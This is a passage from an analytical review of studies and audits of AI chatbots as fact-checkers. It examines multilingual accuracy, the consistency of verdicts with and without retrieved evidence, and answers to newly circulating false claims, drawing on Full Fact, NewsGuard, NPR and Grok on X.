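| Tamil | 59% | 70% | 55% | 81% |
| Chinese | 44% | 65% | 85% | 76% |
| Telugu | 27% | 60% | 84% | 83% |
| Azerbaijani | 23% | 37% | 44% | 62% |

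In the original languages, GPT-3.5's accuracy without search ranged from 23% in Azerbaijani to 85% in Indonesian. With search, the range was 44% to 90%. The claims differed between languages, so these gaps don't measure how much better the model is in one language than another. Some fact-checkers cover local stories and others international hoaxes, and the share of false claims also varies. Even in English, accuracy from memory was only 61%.

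Comparing each claim with its own translation avoids this problem. Without search, translating claims into English raised accuracy in 10 of the 13 languages, and the average gain across all 13 was nine points. The F1 score rose in every language except Thai. With search, the average gain in accuracy was about six points, and translation lowered accuracy in five languages, including Chinese and Hebrew. One possible reason is that English queries find less local coverage.

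Even these comparisons may not use the same claims throughout. Quelle and Bovet seem to have left some claims out, as in their PolitiFact test. GPT-3.5 with search scored 50.00% on the original Thai claims, which is impossible for a sample of 69. They report accuracy and F1 scores but not how many verdicts changed when the claims were translated, and that number could be much larger than the difference in scores.

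Translation has also helped small models that already have good evidence. In Shah's experiment with European fact-checks, Llama 3.1 8B answered "refuted" for 18% of the refuted Romanian claims, and for 51% after machine translation into English. In Greek, the share rose from 25% to 64%. Qwen 2.5 7B gained only 8 percentage points in Romanian and 4 in Greek. Even with translation, Llama stayed below the 80% it reached on a different set of claims in English.

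*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 1,500 claims in eight languages, so differences between languages can't come from different claims. Half the claims are true, and the set mixes encyclopedic claims with the kind that fact-checkers take up. Eight open models judged them from memory. Of the claims a model judged correctly in English, it misjudged an average of 15.7% in another language.

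The average gap between English and the other languages was 4.6 points across the eight models. The smallest models had the largest gaps. Llama 3B had an ROC-AUC of 86 in English but only 52 in Arabic, barely better than guessing.

The researchers then tested whether the models lacked the information outside English or had it but failed to express it. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether a claim was true. In Arabic, the classifier scored 87 using the hidden states of the same Llama model, while the model's own verdicts scored 52. From comparisons like this, the researchers attribute 2.6 points of the average gap to missing information and 2.1 to a failure to turn information into a verdict.

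To recover the unexpressed part, they adjusted the hidden states while the model was running. For a claim in Arabic, the adjustment is:

new h = (h − m_Arabic) R + m_English

Here h is the hidden state, and the two m's are the average hidden states for Arabic and English claims. R is a rotation that brings the states of 750 Arabic claims as close as possible to those of the same claims in English. A rotation preserves the distances between claims, so it can't add or remove information about which ones are true. It only changes the direction in which that information lies, so that the part of the model that produces the verdict can use it.

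On the other 750 claims, this raised Llama 3B's score in Arabic from 52 to 84. Across all models and languages, it cut the share of claims lost in moving from English from 15.7% to 12.3%. It closed 75% of the average gap, more than the estimated 2.1 points would allow, so the estimated split between missing and unexpressed knowledge is probably rough.

This is stronger evidence of unexpressed knowledge than INTRA provided, because the verdicts came from the model's own output. A trained classifier could have learned to detect wording typical of false claims, but the rotation doesn't use the truth labels, although the researchers did use them to choose which layers to adjust. Still, much of the improvement was in small models that handle some languages badly.

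Larger commercial models may be more consistent across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares how models answer questions on policy votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. These figures exclude refusals, and Mistral refused 42% of the questions in Romansh. They also concern opinions, so they don't show how consistently GPT-5.4 judges facts.

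### Ten weeks of daily questions

For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact counts a chatbot as consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

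Many of the answers were reliable, and none of the chatbots repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. More often, chatbots presented old information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Daily testing can reveal errors that a single test would usually miss. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 2% of the time, one test will almost certainly look fine, but over 70 days the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 76%:

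1 − 0.98⁷⁰ = 0.76

For the same reason, "never changed its answer in ten weeks" is a much stricter standard than "gave the same answer three times".

It is harder to tell why an answer changed. The company may have updated the model, a search may have returned different pages, or the model may have varied by chance. The facts may also have changed, in which case a chatbot that kept giving the same answer would be wrong. Asking each question several times each day would help, because differences within a day are mostly due to chance, and any extra variation between days must have another cause.

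### Whether evidence steadies verdicts

Retrieval could make verdicts more or less consistent. Giving a model the same decisive document every time could reduce guessing. But a live search can return different pages on different days or for different wordings of a claim, which adds a source of variation that isn't present when a model works from memory.

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, tested models on the same claims with and without evidence. They used 84 false claims that cite real biomedical studies and misrepresent them. The models judged each claim from memory, with selected passages from the cited study, and with the full study. They did so three times in each setting, except that Claude Sonnet 4.6 has results from only one run with the full study. The table shows the share of claims that got the same verdict in all three runs, and the share of all verdicts that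 were "incorrect", the right answer for every claim. The results with evidence use the more detailed of two prompts:

| Model | Same verdict: memory | Same: passages | Same: full study | Right: memory | Right: passages | Right: full study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 95% | 73% | 85% | 69% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 98% | 100% | 77% | 48% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 94% | – | 79% | 67% | 76% |
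| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 87% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 73% |

With selected passages, GPT-5 and both Claude models became more consistent, while Qwen3-32B became less consistent. The number of claims with consistent verdicts rose by 14 for GPT-5 and fell by 11 for Qwen, and neither change is likely to be chance. With the full study, GPT-5 was consistent on five fewer claims than from memory, a difference that could easily be chance. So evidence doesn't always make a model's verdicts more consistent, even when it is identical in every run.

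Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of how consistent verdicts can be wrong. When given the full study, it never changed its verdict between runs, yet it labelled 39% of the false claims "correct". The studies are real and often support part of the claim, so a model that misses the exaggeration will take the study as confirmation each time it reads it.

Evidence lowered the share of right verdicts for all four models, partly because of how the test was designed. Every claim was false, so a model that labelled everything "incorrect" would have scored 100% on both measures. The reviews that debunked the claims are also public, so the models may have remembered some of them.

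The prompt mattered as much as the evidence. When GPT-5 got the selected passages with a shorter prompt, it was consistent on 77% of the claims instead of 95%, and right 42% of the time instead of 69%. The memory test used a third prompt, so Ghafoor and colleagues' comparison between memory and evidence changes the prompt as well as the evidence.

The order of the evidence can change a verdict too. Pavlíček and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B judge each of 300 claims five times, shuffling the passages each time, and took the majority verdict. The model reached the same verdict all five times on only 200 claims. Using the majority verdict instead of a single reading corrected 17 verdicts and made 7 wrong. In an earlier test on 100 claims, reordering the passages changed whether the verdict was right on ten of them. Six changed in one direction and four in the other, so accuracy moved by only two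 points.

A search engine can change both the order of the pages and the pages themselves. Take a claim that the model gets right 40% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with a decisive page, and assume that a failed search leaves it no worse off than memory. With two possible verdicts, the formula p² + (1 − p)² gives these rates of agreement between two runs:

| How often the search finds the page | Accuracy | Agreement between two runs |
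|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 52% |
| Half the time | 67.5% | 56% |
| Always | 95% | 90.5% |

A search that finds the relevant page half the time greatly improves a model's accuracy here but barely makes its verdicts more consistent. It can even make them less consistent by correcting only some of the wrong ones. If a model always gets a claim wrong from memory, it gives the same verdict every time. With this search, its accuracy rises from 0% to 47.5%, while agreement between its repeated verdicts falls from 100% to about 50%.

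Search might more reliably make verdicts consistent across languages if it leads a model to the same pages whichever language the user writes in. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that they relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about non-English news. Nine of the ten most-cited sites were primarily in English. Shared sources could make the answers more alike, but they could also give every user the same mistake about a story that only the local press has covered properly.

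Quelle and Bovet's results fit the idea that search narrows the differences between languages, since the range of accuracy across the original languages shrank from 62 points to 46. But they don't report how often a claim got the same verdict in both languages. Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Ghafoor and colleagues reports how consistent verdicts were on the same claims with and without evidence, and it supplied fixed documents. None compares repeated verdicts from memory with repeated verdicts from fresh web searches, so they don't show whether search makes a chatbot's fact-checks more consistent in everyday use.

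## Chatbots with web search on newly circulating false claims

A false claim is hardest to check in its first hours, when the model's training data doesn't include it and a search may find no fact-check. Older facts are sometimes enough to check it, as salary records could have been for the congressional pay-raise rumour. But there may be no such records for a claim about a supposed recent event, and the first search results may be pages that spread the claim.

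NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, describes a story that spread in June 2025 claiming that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The carrier Cargolux denied on its website that any flight had entered Iranian airspace, but versions of the story filled the search results. *The Telegraph* and News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates as reliable, had run it, so a chatbot that trusted only reputable outlets could still have got it wrong.

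Accurate news reports can also lead a chatbot to a wrong answer. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Grok repeatedly labeled the video real and cited CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN. Those outlets had correctly reported Iranian strikes, but their reports didn't show that the video was genuine.

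DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, also tracked Grok's answers about a single fake. An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport had more than 6.8 million views, and Grok replied to 312 requests to verify it. At first, 31% of the replies said it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute. Then X displayed a Community Note, a short correction that users write and rate. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 pm, and Grok was citing it by 2:40. Grok went on to cite the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few replies still called the footage real.

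### From refusing to answering

Some companies used to have their chatbots refuse sensitive news questions. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes a test of three chatbots on 100 questions each, in the two weeks before the UK general election of July 2024. ChatGPT-4o was correct 78% of the time and Perplexity 83%. Google's Gemini answered only ten questions, and got two wrong and one only partly right.

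Gemini probably declined to answer because of Google's restrictions on election topics, not because of low confidence in particular answers. Of the 100 questions, 45 were about voting procedure and other basics, such as the date of the election, and Gemini must have declined at least 35 of those.

The other two scores are weak evidence of how well chatbots handle new falsehoods. Only 48 questions were about claims that fact-checkers had examined. If ChatGPT answered all the others correctly, it got about 26 of the 48 right, or 54%. The fact-checks were also already online, and ChatGPT linked to Full Fact more often than to any other source.

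A year later, the leading chatbots had stopped refusing. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares how ten of them responded to false claims in the news. The first row of the table follows from the other two:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

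The headline is correct, but chatbots also debunked more claims than before. They answered 31 more of every 100 questions, giving 14 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites.

The choice of claims may explain part of the increase, because each audit uses a new set. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the share of false claims repeated in July 2025 at 20%. The rate therefore rose by 15 points in a month, nearly as much as the 17 points over the whole year, and the chatbots can hardly have got that much worse so quickly. In January 2026 it was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit covered 11 chatbots but only ten claims, so a single claim could move the result by up to ten points.

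### Before and after Full Fact's articles

Full Fact, which also runs the daily benchmark, has tested chatbots on claims it had not yet published an article about. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing, then again afterwards.

In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards, five of which are earlier mistakes that hadn't gone away. Many entries name several models, so the number of wrong answers is higher:

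| Model | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| All | 60 | 7 |

If Full Fact repeated every question and listed every remaining error, the chatbots no longer gave 90% of their original wrong answers. In several cases, Full Fact's article clearly caused the change. Grok had been wrong about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model had been wrong about an invented confrontation in the House of Commons. Both cited Full Fact in their corrected answers.

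Other corrections may have come from news reports published in the meantime, and some answers would have changed by chance. A model with a 50% chance of being wrong each time would correct about half of its errors on a second try without any new evidence.

Chatbots also sometimes repeated an error after a fact-check had been published. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to call real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and Grok continued to call an AI-generated video of a protest real. Grok withdrew a quotation that it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

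Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so these results don't give an error rate. Errors on 33 claims would be terrible out of 40 but fairly good out of 400. Grok's 23 wrong answers still suggest that it did worse than the others, if all five models got the same questions.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to social-media posts instead of the images. The use of links matters because 27 of the 33 claims were about pictures or video, and a model that can't open the image has to judge it from the surrounding text.

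Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact-checks were presumably online, so the result is comparable to Full Fact's second round of questions rather than its first.

Grok's answers about the 2026 Iran war show the same reliance on published fact-checks. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok mentioned it three times on 27 February, the day before the war began, then 147 times the next day and 214 times the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages.

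That count includes only replies that named a fact-checker, so it doesn't measure Grok's overall accuracy. During the war, ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) had collected contrary examples, in which Grok gave the wrong time or place for footage or changed its answer with the language of the question. Both articles can be right, and neither shows which kind of answer was more common.

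A chatbot may also be unable to read a published fact-check. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the software that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Chatbots did better in an experiment on foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true. As an example of the second kind, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled.

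In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and any AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo showed above their results.

An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots met all three criteria about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't warn until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

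NPR compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often, even though the standard was generous to search engines. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, and a user might not click on it.

AI summaries did worse than both. They debunked the narratives more than half the time overall, but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries usually debunked the falsehood, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. These results cover different sets of queries, though. Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 queries and Bing for fewer than half, so Bing's result is based on at most 14 summaries.

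Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, suggests two reasons for the chatbots' success. They sometimes assess who is making a claim, as ChatGPT did when it traced the reported size of a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media. They can also use sources in languages the user doesn't read. In one of Caulfield's own searches, a chatbot found a Turkish-language debunking of a conspiracy theory, the only one that existed in any language.

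I suspect timing helped at least as much. Some of the narratives were seven months old by July, and NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every one. Even if a chatbot couldn't read those reports, other outlets had had time to cover the stories. Full Fact asked its first questions, mostly about images, before its own article existed. Comparing the two tests can't show how much each difference mattered, but both made NPR's task easier.

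Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In the experiment, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. Those sites may have misled Claude, or it may have found little else to cite on the harder questions.

Google called the test queries "rare" and argued that many of the failed responses offered useful context and links. NPR's test also had only 30 questions per chatbot, too few to distinguish chatbots with similar scores. A chatbot that debunked 75% would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

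### Grok as a fact-checker on X

On X, users choose which claims to check by tagging an assistant under a post. The 2026 study by Renault and colleagues found that Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But in an earlier version of the paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, the Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time on 100 posts and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, compared with 64.0% among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

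Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one called a post true and the other called it false. Most of their disagreement was about partly true or uncertain posts, so the low rates above don't mean that nearly half of the bots' verdicts were plainly false.

Agreement between Grok and Perplexity was much higher when Wack and Warren left out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve. Perplexity then agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Since both systems search the web, they may share errors as well as correct answers.

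Another comparison treats Community Notes' judgments as correct. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, cites the Renault study's finding that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading. This measures only the bots' errors on misleading posts, because Community Notes doesn't display notes that confirm a post.

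Grok usually answers before a Community Note is available. In Wack and Warren's data, its typical reply took 59 seconds, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Of the 968 posts that eventually displayed a note, only 55 had one before anybody asked Grok. Most posts that users ask Grok about never display a note. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that only 7,745 of 69,157 such posts (11%) overlapped with Community Notes at all.

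If Grok relies on Community Notes and also leads people to write fewer of them, it could become less accurate. Glauser reports that submissions of notes fell substantially around the time the Grok bot launched in March 2025, though the timing doesn't prove that Grok caused the fall.

### How the choice of claims changes the error rate

Tests that start from ordinary questions don't necessarily produce lower error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The next table shows how much the material and the definition of failure differ between tests:

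| Test | Material | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2024 | Election questions, about half from fact-checks | Answer not fully correct | 17–22%, without Gemini |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten falsehoods in the news | Repeating the falsehood | Just over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 state-backed falsehoods | Not clearly debunking | About 25% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | News questions (election answers only) | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
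| *@Grok Is This True?* | Posts that users had queried | Disagreeing with a fact-checker | 42–46% |

Forum AI's rate is higher than NPR's partly because a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If an answer makes ten factual statements and each has a 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 34%:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.34

NPR judged only the central claim, so an answer with a wrong date could still count as a debunking.

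The wording of the questions also matters. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard used neutral, leading and malicious prompts in August 2025. A malicious prompt tests whether a chatbot will help spread a falsehood, which is a different problem from giving a sincere user a wrong answer.

NewsGuard's and NPR's tests also contain only false claims, so they don't show how often a chatbot wrongly rejects true ones. After a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, genuine footage spread alongside posts claiming it came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan.

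Suppose a chatbot fails on 25% of false claims, as in NPR's test, and half of the claims it gets are true, about the share Grok found on X. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims, its overall error rate is 15%. If it rejects 40% of them, its error rate is 32.5%. NPR's test would give it the same score in both cases.
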